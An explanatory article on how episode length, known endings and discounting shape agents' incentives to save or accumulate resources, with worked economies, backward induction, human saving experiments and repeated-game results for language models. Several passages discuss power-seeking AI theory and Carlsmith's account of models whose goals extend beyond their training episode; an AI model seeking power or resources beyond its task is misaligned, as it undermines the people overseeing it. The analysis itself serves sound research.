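# How episode endings, horizon length and discounting shape an agent's incentive to accumulate resources

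## Episodes, horizons and what makes a stored resource worth having

An agent that acts over many steps can use a resource now or save it. Saving it is worthwhile only if it can add to the agent's reward later. That depends on when the run stops, whether the agent knows when that is, how heavily it discounts delayed rewards, and how the final score counts anything left over. Economists study this choice as saving and investment. In artificial intelligence, it comes up whenever a researcher decides how long an agent will run. It also matters for safety, because some researchers expect capable AI systems to gather money, computing power and influence almost regardless of their goals. Simulated economies are one place to look for such behavior, but what an agent does with resources in a simulation depends partly on how the simulation ends.

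### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The *agent* is whatever chooses the actions, and the environment is everything it acts on. The two interact in *steps*. In the formal setup of *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), the agent takes an action at each step, then receives an observation and a *reward*, which is a single number. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a set of probabilities over actions, for every history the agent might have seen. In *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), the agent's goal is to choose the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

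A language-model agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so its outputs act on an environment over many steps. The length of a run has no single natural unit. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) lists loop iterations, tool calls, tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), clock time and changes to outside systems as separate measures, which can diverge widely. In one run it describes, an agent in a simulated software company took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two changes outside itself, renaming a user account and sending a message to the wrong person. In the examples below, a step means one round of action and reward.

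An *episode* is one run of an environment, from its start state to the point where it stops. The *horizon* is the number of steps over which the agent's rewards count. The horizon often matches the episode's length, but an agent whose rewards count for ten steps can be in an episode of a hundred. Leike treats a finite horizon as a weighting of the future in which every step up to some step *m* has the same weight and every later step has weight zero, so the agent has no stake in what happens after *m*.

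It also matters whether the episode length is fixed. *Finite-Sample Analysis of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes problems in which all episodes have the same length from problems in which an episode ends on reaching a terminal state, at a time that may vary by chance. When the length is fixed, the best policy generally depends on the step number as well as the state. With the same stock of grain, the best action may be different at step 3 and step 98, so an agent that cannot tell the current step may be unable to follow the best policy.

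The last basic term is *continuation value*, the best total reward still obtainable from a given state onward. Write *r*(*t*) for the reward at step *t* and *T* for the last step that counts. For an agent in state *s* at step *t*,

V(s, t) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T).

This defines exactly what a stored resource is worth. For an agent holding *W* units at step *t*, one more unit is worth V(W+1, t) − V(W, t), all else being equal. This difference is zero if the extra unit cannot raise any reward that still counts, even if it would have been useful earlier.

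### A different "time horizon"

The word "horizon" has another meaning in AI news. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, publishes a "time horizon" for each model it tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, in hours of work by a human expert, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task the model can complete, not how long the model runs. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. In a note published by METR in January (METR, 2026), one of the original work's main authors again rejected the idea that time horizon means how long an AI can work independently.

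The two quantities can differ greatly. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times. For an agent whose rewards accumulate across all thousand problems, the horizon in the sense used here is the entire sequence, and a tool built during the first problem could help with the 999 that follow. From here on, "horizon" alone means the steps over which rewards count.

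### Resources as score and resources as means

An agent may want a resource because it counts directly toward the score or because it helps the agent achieve something else. If a game ends by counting gold coins, one more coin adds one point whether an hour remains or a second. Seed grain, a key, a spare part or a trained skill is valuable only for what the agent can still do with it, so its value falls to zero when no steps remain. Many resources are valuable in both ways. Cash in a business simulation buys stock during the run and often counts toward the result at the end.

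Theories of resource-seeking AI are mainly about means. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they offer money as an example of something useful for many of them. Their formal measure averages over many possible reward functions. For a state *s* and a discount factor γ (the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay),

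POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where V* is the best discounted total obtainable from *s* under a given reward function, and R(s) is the reward for being in *s* already. The subtraction removes a reward the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose the rewards of states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. A dead end then has power 1/2, the average of one draw. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in the better of two places has power 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws.

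Turner and colleagues' smallest example shows how this definition depends on the future. An agent chooses between two branches, and the right one contains a copy of everything on the left plus further options. For a far-sighted agent, more reward functions favor going right. When γ is 0, only the next state counts, so the two branches are equally likely to be the better choice despite the extra options later on the right. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), concludes more generally that how much an action seeks power depends on the discount rate, and that short-sighted policies might tend to gather short-term power and far-sighted ones long-term power.

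An agent may not pursue a resource even if it would be useful. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) raises this as an objection to the whole line of argument. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not necessarily rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, the mathematics of horizons can show when an agent has a reason to accumulate resources, but other reasons may outweigh that one.

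Thorstad also discusses a simple agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. The agent acquired the goal of collecting keys, and where keys were plentiful it gathered them and ignored the chests. An agent like this might keep collecting with one step left, when a key can no longer open anything. Experimenters can test for this by bringing the end of the episode close. If the agent stops accumulating, it was probably treating the resource as a means. If it continues, it may value the resource for itself, or it may not have registered that the end is near.

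Thorstad doubts that language models would make the key collector's mistake, and reports that GPT-4o, when asked, answered that hoarding keys is counterproductive. This shows that the model can describe the right strategy, but its behavior over a long run would be stronger evidence of whether it avoids the mistake.

### Two example economies

Two small economies serve as worked examples in what follows. In both, the resource is a means, unless a scoring rule says otherwise.

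The *grain store* starts with a stock of *W* units. At each step the agent spends an amount *c*, anything from none of the stock to all of it, and receives a reward that depends on *c*. The rest grows by a factor *g* and becomes the stock for the next step:

next stock = g × (W − c).

With 100 units in store, *g* = 1.1 and *c* = 20, the agent keeps 80 units, which grow to 88. If *g* equals 1, the remaining grain stays at 80 units, and if *g* is below 1, some of it rots.

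The reward takes one of two forms. Under *linear* reward the agent receives *c* itself, so only the total spent matters. Under *logarithmic* reward it receives the natural logarithm of *c*, so each further unit spent in the same step adds less than the one before. Spending 10 units in each of two steps earns about 4.61 in total under logarithmic reward, while spending 19 and then 1 earns about 2.94. Linear reward gives 20 in both cases. Logarithmic reward also heavily penalises steps with almost no spending, because the logarithm falls without limit as *c* approaches zero. Grain still in the store when the episode ends earns nothing by default.

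The grain store is similar to the "cake eating" problem in economics. *Optimal Savings I*, one of QuantEcon's open lectures on computational economics, describes this problem as choosing how much to enjoy today and how much to leave for the future. *Cake Eating III*, also from QuantEcon, replaces the cake with a harvest that regrows if the eater saves some seed. Growth in that version is partly random and the returns to saving are nonlinear, whereas the grain store keeps *g* fixed so that a reader can check the results by hand.

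The *machine* is an all-or-nothing investment that the agent may make at any step or never. Buying it subtracts 12 units of reward at that step and adds 1 unit at each later step until the episode ends. The machine does not wear out, and by default it has no resale value. The agent can eat stored grain at any later step, but it can recover the 12 units only through the machine's output over the remaining steps.

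In the simulated labor market of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), language-model agents choose between training, which benefits them later, and bidding for work now. An agent that reasons only one period ahead bids more often than the best investment strategy would, and the researchers observed this pattern in their experiments.

### Why the ending matters when reading an experiment

Suppose an agent that aims only to maximize total reward is run twice in the grain store, with *g* above 1 and linear reward, and only the episode length changes. If the episode lasts one step, the agent eats everything, and an observer might call it greedy. If many steps lie ahead, it leaves the grain to grow, and the observer might call it thrifty or, in an AI safety experiment, report that it hoards.

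Some evidence suggests that just describing how a game will end can change a language model's behavior. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, had models from the Qwen 2.5 family play a game in which four players each receive 20 tokens per round and may put any of them into a shared pot, which pays every player 0.4 tokens for each token in it. The models cooperated more when the game was open-ended, with a stated chance of continuing, than when it had a known number of rounds. But they did not cut their contributions in an announced last round, although a player who worked out the consequences would have. The models are small and now old, so the result is best read as showing that the ending rule can matter, not as a measurement of current systems.

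The opposite difficulty is that agents sometimes hold on to resources when nobody can say what future they are saving for. In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) placed 100 language-model agents in a simulated Nepalese town and gave 20 of them, chosen at random, 5,000 rupees each. After 311 simulated hours, the recipients still held 96.7% of the money. Two estimates put the share they spent at 3 to 4%, against 20 to 50% for human households that receive a windfall. Regmi and colleagues describe the agents as savers, which fits the balances, but the agents may have expected a long future, found little worth buying, or rarely thought to spend. Replacing the underlying model changed every outcome the researchers measured, which suggests that something in the models affects the saving but does not show which of these explanations is right.

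A short run can also mislead by hiding slow changes. In the same town, the correlation between agents' wealth ranks at the start and at the end was 0.964 after two simulated weeks, 0.832 after twelve, and 0.752 in the one run that lasted 26 weeks. A researcher who stopped at two weeks would have reported that wealth ranks were nearly fixed. A slow process could explain the difference between these runs without any change in the agents' incentives.

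### Three clocks

So far "the end" has meant the end of one simulated run. A language-model agent faces at least three kinds of ending, which can come at different times.

The *simulated episode* consists of the environment's own steps. Counting them can still be ambiguous, because the town's world clock advances an hour at a time while each agent wakes and acts on its own schedule within the hour.

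The *training episode* is the period after an action over which training directly penalizes the model for ignoring the results. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls this the incentivized episode and distinguishes it from the unit that developers find natural to call an episode, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user. If training starts on January 1 and finishes on July 1, the incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, and it may be far shorter. The model's goals can still extend beyond this period. In Carlsmith's example, developers train a model to collect gold coins within ten minutes, and it ends up with the goal of collecting them over all time. He also points out that a model may measure time in simulated steps or tokens, which need not match calendar time, because training can pause and a user can take hours to reply.

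The *deployment* is the period over which the agent's actions have effects. Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents*, observe that deployed agents still act within an episode, typically one context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) followed by a stop, while the work may last weeks. Their agent spent ten days reproducing a published machine-learning result. Its context was reset 47 times, and it carried its plans and findings across the resets in files. It used 2,215 of the 3,000 hours of processor time in its budget. If it had treated each context window as its whole future, it would have had no reason to write those files or to leave any of the budget for the next day.

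## How a known last step makes saving pointless for a single agent

If an agent acts alone, knows which step is the last, and earns nothing for what it leaves behind, saving at the last step is pointless. Saving one step earlier may be well worthwhile, but only because the agent can use what it saved at the last step. *Backward induction* extends this reasoning to the whole episode by finding the best choice at the last step, then the best choice at the second-last step given that answer, and so on back to the start.

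It is easier to count steps left than steps taken. Write Vₙ(W) for the continuation value of a stock *W* with *n* steps left, including the present one, and u(c) for the reward from spending *c*. For the grain store,

V₀(W) = 0

Vₙ(W) = the maximum, over c from 0 to W, of u(c) + Vₙ₋₁(g × (W − c)).

The first line sets the value of grain after the last step to zero, because the episode is known to end there. The second line gives the agent's choice at each step between spending a unit for immediate reward and keeping it, which leaves the agent with *g* units and one fewer step to use them.

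### The grain store with logarithmic reward

With one step left, the agent maximizes ln(c) and nothing else, so it spends the whole stock and V₁(W) = ln(W).

With two steps left, the agent maximizes ln(c) + ln(g × (W − c)). Spending a little more now increases the current reward at the rate 1/c and reduces the last step's reward at the rate 1/(W − c). These rates are equal when c = W − c, so the agent spends half of W now.

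With *n* steps left, the continuation value of what the agent keeps is (n − 1) times the logarithm of the next stock, plus a constant that its choice cannot affect. The balance becomes 1/c = (n − 1)/(W − c), which gives

c = W/n, and Vₙ(W) = n × ln(W/n) + (n(n − 1)/2) × ln(g).

The agent spends 10% of its current stock when ten steps are left, 50% when two are left and all of it on the last step. The course notes *Chapter 11. Dynamic Programming* present the same problem without growth, as a simplified case of lifetime saving with no wage, interest or discounting, a logarithmic reward and an empty account at the end.

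The growth factor *g* does not appear in the share spent. Faster growth makes each unit kept yield more grain, but it also makes the agent richer later, when each further unit adds less reward. Under logarithmic reward the two effects cancel exactly. Growth does change the amounts, as a ten-step episode starting with 100 units shows:

| Steps left | Share spent | Stock, g = 1 | Spent, g = 1 | Stock, g = 1.1 | Spent, g = 1.1 |
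|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 100 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| 5 | 20% | 50 | 10 | 80.5 | 16.1 |
| 2 | 50% | 20 | 10 | 42.9 | 21.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 10 | 23.6 | 23.6 |

Without growth, the agent spends 10 units at every step, so the share of its remaining wealth that it spends rises from 10% to 100%. A researcher who plotted only that share might wrongly conclude that the agent spends more near the end.

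The value of an extra unit of grain also falls gradually. For an agent holding 100 units, one more adds about 0.10 to total reward with ten steps left and about 0.01 with one step left. This gain is roughly *n*/*W*, where *n* is the number of steps left and *W* is the current stock, so at a given stock the incentive to get more grain is proportional to the time remaining.

In a longer episode, the same rule makes the agent accumulate resources. With *g* at 1.1, the stock grows whenever more than 11 steps remain. In a 50-step episode, the agent starts with 100 units and spends only 2 of them on the first step. The stock grows to about 905 units with 11 steps left, and the agent then runs it down to nothing.

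The rule gives a choice for every possible stock, so it also covers an agent that has made mistakes. An agent that has spent too much by the halfway point should still spend 1/n of what remains. Experimenters use this to separate an agent's current mistakes from the effects of its earlier ones.

### Linear reward pushes spending to the end

Under linear reward, the best choice at the last step is again to spend everything, so V₁(W) = W. With two steps left, a unit spent now earns 1 and a unit kept earns *g* at the last step. If *g* is 1.1, the agent does better to keep every unit. The same is true at each earlier step, so Vₙ(W) = 1.1ⁿ⁻¹ × W. In a ten-step episode, the agent spends nothing for nine steps and then spends 1.1⁹, or about 2.36, times its starting stock.

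A known last step makes leftover resources worthless, but an agent may still accumulate them before then. Where stocks grow, the agent may delay all its spending until the final step. Until it spends its grain at the tenth step, this agent would be indistinguishable from one that hoards grain for its own sake.

The result depends sharply on *g*. If grain rots, so that *g* is below 1, the agent eats everything at the first step. If *g* is 1, every schedule that empties the store by the end gives the same total, so the timing of an agent's spending doesn't show how well it plans, and the only mistake is leaving grain uneaten at the end.

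### The machine and the payback rule

If the agent bought the machine at the last step, it would give up 12 units of reward and get nothing back. If it buys the machine at step *t* of a *T*-step episode, it gets back 1 unit at each later step, or *T* − *t* in all, so it gains reward overall only if more than 12 steps follow the purchase. In a 50-step episode, the machine is worth buying up to step 37, when 13 steps follow and the net gain is 1 unit. At step 38 the agent breaks even, and from step 39 onward it loses reward by buying.

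Under this payback rule, the agent should buy the machine if the number of steps left after the purchase exceeds the machine's price divided by its output per step. Buying at step 1 is best, with a net gain of 37, and each step of delay reduces that gain by one unit. The cut-off therefore matters mainly to an agent that finds the machine late.

The rule depends only on how many steps remain. In a 1,000-step episode, the machine is worth buying up to step 987. In an episode of 13 steps or fewer, no purchase can make a profit. A researcher who tests for investment in ten-step episodes would find none, even in an agent that would buy immediately if it had 50 steps.

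Choices close to the cut-off are weak evidence because mistakes there lose little. An agent that slightly miscounts the remaining steps could buy at step 40, which loses only 2 units. Buying at step 49 loses 11 units and is much harder to reconcile with an agent that knows the end is near and cares only about total reward.

### Reserves against a shock

An agent may also hold resources in case something goes wrong. Suppose a shock has a 2% chance of striking at each step. The chance that at least one strikes during the next *n* steps is

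1 − 0.98ⁿ,

which is about 64% with 50 steps left and 10% with five. The danger at any one step has not changed. There are simply fewer steps in which the reserve could prove useful.

Suppose the agent can trade 10 units of reward for spare parts that would prevent a loss of 30 at the next shock and have no other use. With 50 steps left, the parts save about 19 units on average. With five left, they save about 3. The trade is worthwhile only when at least 21 steps remain. An agent that lets its spare parts run out late in an episode may look careless even though it has made the right choice.

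The result is different if the reserve has another use. Under linear reward with no growth, the agent loses nothing by keeping grain for emergencies, because it can eat whatever is left at the last step. It can therefore rationally hold a reserve of grain until the end, but not a reserve of spare parts, which have no other use.

### Far from the end, the ending hardly matters

An agent with 50 steps and an agent with 5,000 steps both buy the machine at step 1. Their policies differ only near the end. Economists found the same pattern in models of national growth and named it after the turnpike, an American toll road. Robert Dorfman, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow introduced the comparison in 1958. A driver goes a little out of the way to join the fast road, stays on it for most of the trip and leaves it near the destination.

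Fonseca's *Optimal Growth* describes a model in which a planner divides output between consumption and new capital, and must finish with at least a set amount of capital. If time is short, the planner heads almost directly for that amount. With more time, the best path bends closer to the one that would be best if the economy never ended. McKenzie's *Turnpike Theory* (1976) proved results of this kind for growth models whose conditions change over time, without assuming that a steady best path exists.

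A small change to the grain store makes the effect easy to check by hand. Suppose the agent sows the grain it does not eat, and the next harvest is 10 times the square root of the amount sown. Sowing 25 units yields 50, while sowing 100 yields only 100. With logarithmic reward and no discounting, backward induction gives these shares to eat:

| Steps left | Share eaten |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 66.7% |
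| 3 | 57.1% |
| 4 | 53.3% |
| 10 | 50.05% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

Far from the end, the agent eats half of every harvest and its stock settles at 50 units. At that level it sows 25, eats 25 and harvests 50 again. It eats noticeably more than half only in the last few steps. The agent behaves this way because diminishing returns create a best size of stock to maintain, and that size does not depend on when the episode stops.

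Piunovskiy (2021), in *Turnpikes and Random Walk*, proves that when a finite-horizon problem has finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, only the last K* choices, for some number K*, can differ from the best actions in the endless version of the problem. In the endless version, every worse action in a state falls short of the best by at least some positive amount, Δ. As the number of steps left grows, the continuation value in the finite problem approaches that of the endless problem, whatever reward the final state carries. Once the two values differ by less than half of Δ in every state, the difference is too small to make a worse action optimal in the finite problem.

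A researcher can test whether an agent plans this way by changing how the final score values leftover resources. The agent should change its behavior only near the end. If its early choices change too, K* may be longer than the episode, or several actions may tie for best in the endless problem. Piunovskiy notes that when there is such a tie, the best action in the finite problem can depend on the problem's length. If neither explanation fits, the agent probably doesn't plan this way.

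Without discounting, the theorem needs a further condition. Piunovskiy proves a version in which early choices are the ones that give the best long-run average reward, provided that the benefit of one extra step becomes the same in every state as the horizon grows. The result can fail without this condition. For example, a ferry might travel between two docks, earning 1 for each crossing and a bonus of 10 if it finishes at its home dock. If it starts from home with an odd number of steps, it must wait for one step to collect the bonus. It loses the same amount whenever it waits, so waiting on the first step is among the best plans, even in an episode of a million and one steps.

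The original grain store with logarithmic reward and no discounting has no turnpike either. Starting with 100 units, the agent spends 2 at the first step of a 50-step episode and 1 at the first step of a 100-step episode. Doubling the episode's length always halves the first step's spending. How much a distant ending affects early behavior therefore depends on the environment. In the sown field, the agent's early behavior is almost the same whether the episode lasts ten steps or a thousand, but in the grain store the agent has to spread a finite supply over every step.

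### People who know the last period

Duffy and Li (2019), in *Lifecycle Consumption Under Different Income Profiles*, gave 119 students at the University of California, Irvine, a task similar to the grain store. Each student played four "lifetimes" of 25 periods. In every period they chose how many tokens to convert into money, with *c* tokens yielding 0.2 × ln(0.01c + 1) dollars. The tokens they kept earned 10% interest. The instructions stated that tokens left after period 25 were worth nothing.

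The experiment varied when income arrived. In one condition, participants received 4,644 tokens in the first period and none afterward, which is equivalent to a grain store with *g* at 1.1. In another, they received 465 tokens every period. The other two cut income for the last eight periods to imitate retirement. Duffy and Li chose the amounts so that the best spending path was the same in all four conditions, rising from 126 tokens in the first period to 2,121 in the last. With a purely logarithmic reward, the best first-period spending for the lump-sum group would have been 1/25 of its tokens, or 186. The 1 inside the experiment's formula reduces the penalty for very low spending, so the best path starts lower and rises more steeply.

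Participants handled the last period well, leaving more than one token unspent in only 11 of the 476 lifetimes. They did much worse earlier, spending about twice the optimal amount in the first three periods and holding savings more than 40% below the optimal level from period 7 through period 22. Past mistakes do not fully explain this, because even compared with the best choice given what they actually held, participants on average spent too much until about period 18, and then too little. Average earnings rose from $8.10 in the first lifetime to $8.71 in the fourth, out of a possible $9.78.

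Using up the stock by the end is poor evidence that an agent planned far ahead. In the grain store with logarithmic reward, an agent that plans over only three steps, including the current one, would spend a third of its stock at each step until the last two. With 25 steps left, it should spend only 4%. But in the last three steps it spends optimally for the stock it still has, and it finishes with nothing.

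Short planning horizons are only one explanation for human overspending. Duffy and Li propose that some people avoid the effort of planning and spend their income as it arrives, especially when that costs them little. With a constant income, participants kept their spending within 100 tokens of their income throughout the lifetime in 8.5% of cases. Nobody did this in the lump-sum condition, where the same habit would have earned only $0.77. This habit helps explain the differences between income patterns, though most participants in every condition did something more complicated.

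A more demanding experiment tested whether people can learn to build up savings and spend them before the end. Brown ran it with Colin Camerer and Zhikang Eric Chua and reports it in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory* (2008). Seventy-two students in California and Singapore played seven lifetimes of 30 periods. Their income was random, and high spending made later spending less rewarding. In the lifetime Brown uses as an illustration, the best plan builds savings of about six times a period's income by period 20 and then draws them down.

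Half the students learned only from their own play. In their first lifetime they spent too much until about period 20, but by the fourth their spending was statistically indistinguishable from the best choice given their holdings. The other half first saw the records of three earlier players: the highest earner, the lowest earner and one picked at random. These students came close to the best choices in their first lifetime. The software automatically spent any remaining cash in period 30, so the experiment tests how people build up and spend down savings, but not whether they recognize that leftover cash is worthless.

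Brown considers whether the students were planning only about ten periods ahead, since in the first lifetime their choices became roughly optimal with ten periods left. A second experiment counts against this. Thirsty students made the same kind of decisions for sips of cola, and some received each drink ten periods after choosing it. If those students were planning only ten periods ahead, they should have spent everything they had, but they did not.

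The errors persist even when lifetimes are short. *Liquidity Constraints, Income Variance, and Buffer Stock Savings* (Duffy and Orland, 2025) used three-period lifetimes with random income. The final step was automatic, so participants made only two decisions per lifetime. After 30 lifetimes, their deviations from the predicted choices had fallen by only about 13% to 25%. Many were reluctant to borrow even when borrowing would have paid, which reflects their attitude to debt rather than limited foresight.

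## What happens when several agents all know the last round

A lone agent that knows when the episode ends may still save resources during most of it, because no other agent can take what it leaves in the store. When agents share a store, each benefits from restraint only if the others hold back too, and in a known last round the others have no reason to. In some games, this leads agents to abandon restraint in every earlier round as well.

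### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists usually make the argument with the *prisoner's dilemma*, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version below, each cell lists the row player's points first, then the column player's.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player always earns more by defecting, getting 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But two players who both defect get only 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

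If the players meet once and care only about their own points, both defect. If they meet repeatedly, each can punish a defection by defecting in the next round, which gives both a reason to cooperate. But suppose both know the game has exactly ten rounds.

1. In round 10, no later round remains in which to punish anyone. The players are back in the single game, and both defect.
2. In round 9, each player knows that the other will defect in round 10 whatever happens now. Cooperating cannot earn any cooperation in return, so both defect.
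3. In round 8, each player expects defection in rounds 9 and 10 whatever happens now, so both defect again. The same reasoning applies to round 7 and to every round before it.

Each player ends with 10 points, whereas steady cooperation would have given each 30. The only lasting benefit of cooperating in one round is that it can make the other player willing to cooperate in the next, and there is no such benefit if the other player will defect anyway.

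The conclusion holds even if we don't solve the game backward. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* points out that every Nash equilibrium of the game with a known length leads to defection in every round.

### The same argument with a shared store

Two agents now share the grain store, with linear reward and a growth factor *g* of 1.1. At each step, each agent can ask for any amount up to the whole stock. If together they ask for more than the store holds, they divide the stock in proportion to their requests.

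At the last step both agents ask for everything, and each gets half. With two steps left, an agent earns 1 from a unit it takes now but only 0.55 from a unit it leaves, because that unit grows to 1.1 and the agents then split it. If the other agent is about to empty the store, holding back earns nothing. Both therefore ask for everything at this step too. With three steps left, each expects the store to be empty after the next step, so a unit left behind is again worth 0.55 at most. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so they empty the store at step 1.

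The store starts with 100 units, so each agent gets 50. If both had waited until the tenth step, as a lone owner would, the store would have held about 236 units, or 118 for each agent.

If the stock grows by a factor of *g* at each step, a unit left behind by one of *n* agents is worth *g*/*n* to that agent. A lone agent therefore saves whenever *g* is above 1, but five agents would save only if *g* were above 5. Even with growth that fast, each agent does best by doing what the others do, so it is stable for all of them to save and also stable for all of them to grab. Knowing which round is last does not determine which of these outcomes they reach.

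### What the argument needs

The players must have *common knowledge* of the last round, meaning that both know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on. To defect in round 9 of a ten-round game for the reason given above, a player has to expect the other to defect in round 10. To defect in round 8, it has to expect the other to expect the same of it. Defecting in round 1 takes nine layers of expectation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from common knowledge of the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible. This proves that cooperative equilibria exist, but doesn't guarantee that players will find one.

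The players must also be rational, care only about their own points, and have common knowledge of both facts. Suppose instead that a player values each of the other's points at a fraction *w* of one of its own. Against a cooperator, it gets 3 + 3*w* by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so if *w* is above 2/3, cooperating is rational even in the last round.

Finally, the single game must have only one equilibrium. Suppose the players have a third option, fighting. A player who fights gets −2 whatever the other does, and an opponent who doesn't fight back gets −3. Mutual fighting is now a second equilibrium, because a player who stops fighting alone loses another point. The players can agree to cooperate in round 9, then defect as usual in round 10 if both cooperated and fight if either didn't. A player who defects in round 9 gains 2 points in that round but loses 3 in round 10. Both players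 therefore have reason to cooperate in round 9, even though they know when the game ends.

### The chain-store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten questioned whether anyone should follow such an argument in practice. In *The Chain Store Paradox* (1978), a chain has a shop in each of 20 towns. A local rival in each town decides, one town after another, whether to open a competing shop. If the rival stays out, it gets a payoff of 1 and the chain gets 5. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives each of them 0.

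In town 20 the chain has no later rival to deter, so it shares the market, and the rival enters because it expects this. A price war in town 19 would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier town. All 20 rivals enter, and the chain collects 40 in total.

A chain that starts by fighting could do much better. Compared with sharing a market, each price war costs the chain 2, and each later rival that stays out earns it 3 more. A rival should stay out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. If the chain fights three rivals, scares off the next 14 and shares the last three markets, it collects 76. Selten accepted the backward argument as logically valid but found deterrence more convincing, and said he would use it himself in the chain's position.

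The argument is weakest once a rival has watched a price war, which should never happen if the argument is right. The rival has seen the chain act against the theory, so it has some reason to expect the chain to do so again.

### How a little doubt sustains cooperation

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues built a theory on this kind of doubt in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1982). In their best-known case, one player thinks there is a small chance that the other plays *tit-for-tat*, cooperating in the first round and then copying the opponent's previous move.

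A simplified calculation shows why a small suspicion that the other player is playing tit-for-tat matters. Suppose *n* rounds remain, and an agent thinks the other player is a tit-for-tat player with probability *p* and otherwise will defect in every round. The agent could defect in every round, or it could test the other player by cooperating, keep cooperating as long as the other player does, and defect in the last round.

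| Plan | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|
| Defect throughout | n + 4 | n |
| Test, then defect in the last round | 3n + 2 | n − 1 |

The test gains 2n − 2 points if the suspicion is right and loses 1 point if it is wrong, so it is worthwhile when

p × (2n − 2) > 1 − p.

An agent with a 10% suspicion should test it when at least 6 rounds remain, while an agent with a 1% suspicion needs at least 51. The same small suspicion can therefore justify cooperation early in a long game but not near the end.

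A selfish opponent can take advantage of this by imitating tit-for-tat, which keeps earning it 3 points a round. If it defects early, it reveals that it is not a tit-for-tat player, and both sides then defect for the rest of the game. Two entirely selfish players may therefore cooperate for most of the game because one of them wrongly suspects that the other plays tit-for-tat. As the rounds run out, the imitation becomes less valuable, and eventually a selfish player defects. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that depends on the strength of the suspicion but not on the length of the game.

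In this theory, a good reputation is a resource that a player accumulates. The player gives up the 5 points it could take now, benefits from the other player's trust in later rounds, and uses up that trust near the end, when it would soon be worthless. Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, applied the idea in companion papers to firms facing new competitors. If rivals suspect that a chain might enjoy price wars, even a chain that dislikes price wars has a reason to fight early on.

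The result depends on what the players suspect. If a selfish player believes its opponent will cooperate no matter what, it should defect immediately.

### How people play

Human players do not follow backward induction from the start. Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation theory directly in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and concluded that it appears to predict behavior well.

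Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), reanalyzed earlier experiments and ran a new one in which participants played many repeated games in succession. The participants gradually settled on threshold strategies: they cooperated as long as the other player did, up to some round, and defected from then on. Among pairs that had established cooperation, the first defection slowly moved earlier as participants gained experience. The size of the payoffs and the length of the game strongly affected how much people cooperated at first, although neither should matter under strict backward induction.

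People can learn to defect earlier without reasoning through the whole game. If most opponents defect in round 10, the best reply is to start defecting in round 9, and once enough players have learned that, the best reply is to start in round 8. A language-model agent that begins each game with no memory of earlier ones cannot learn this way during an experiment. If it defects early, that must come from its training, its instructions, its reasoning or what the opponent has done in the current game.

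### Language models in ten-round games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports the broadest comparison, covering 25 models from seven developers and 38 games. Ten of the games were cooperation games, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma. The prompt stated the total number of rounds, the current round and everything that had happened so far. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices in selected rounds, pooled across the cooperation games.

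| Model | Round 1 | Round 5 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 79.2 | 55.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 73.6 | 60.9 | 32.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9 | 65.6 | 54.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 | 57.4 | 47.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 |

Human players, by Affonso's summary of earlier experiments, typically cooperate in 10 to 20% of final rounds.

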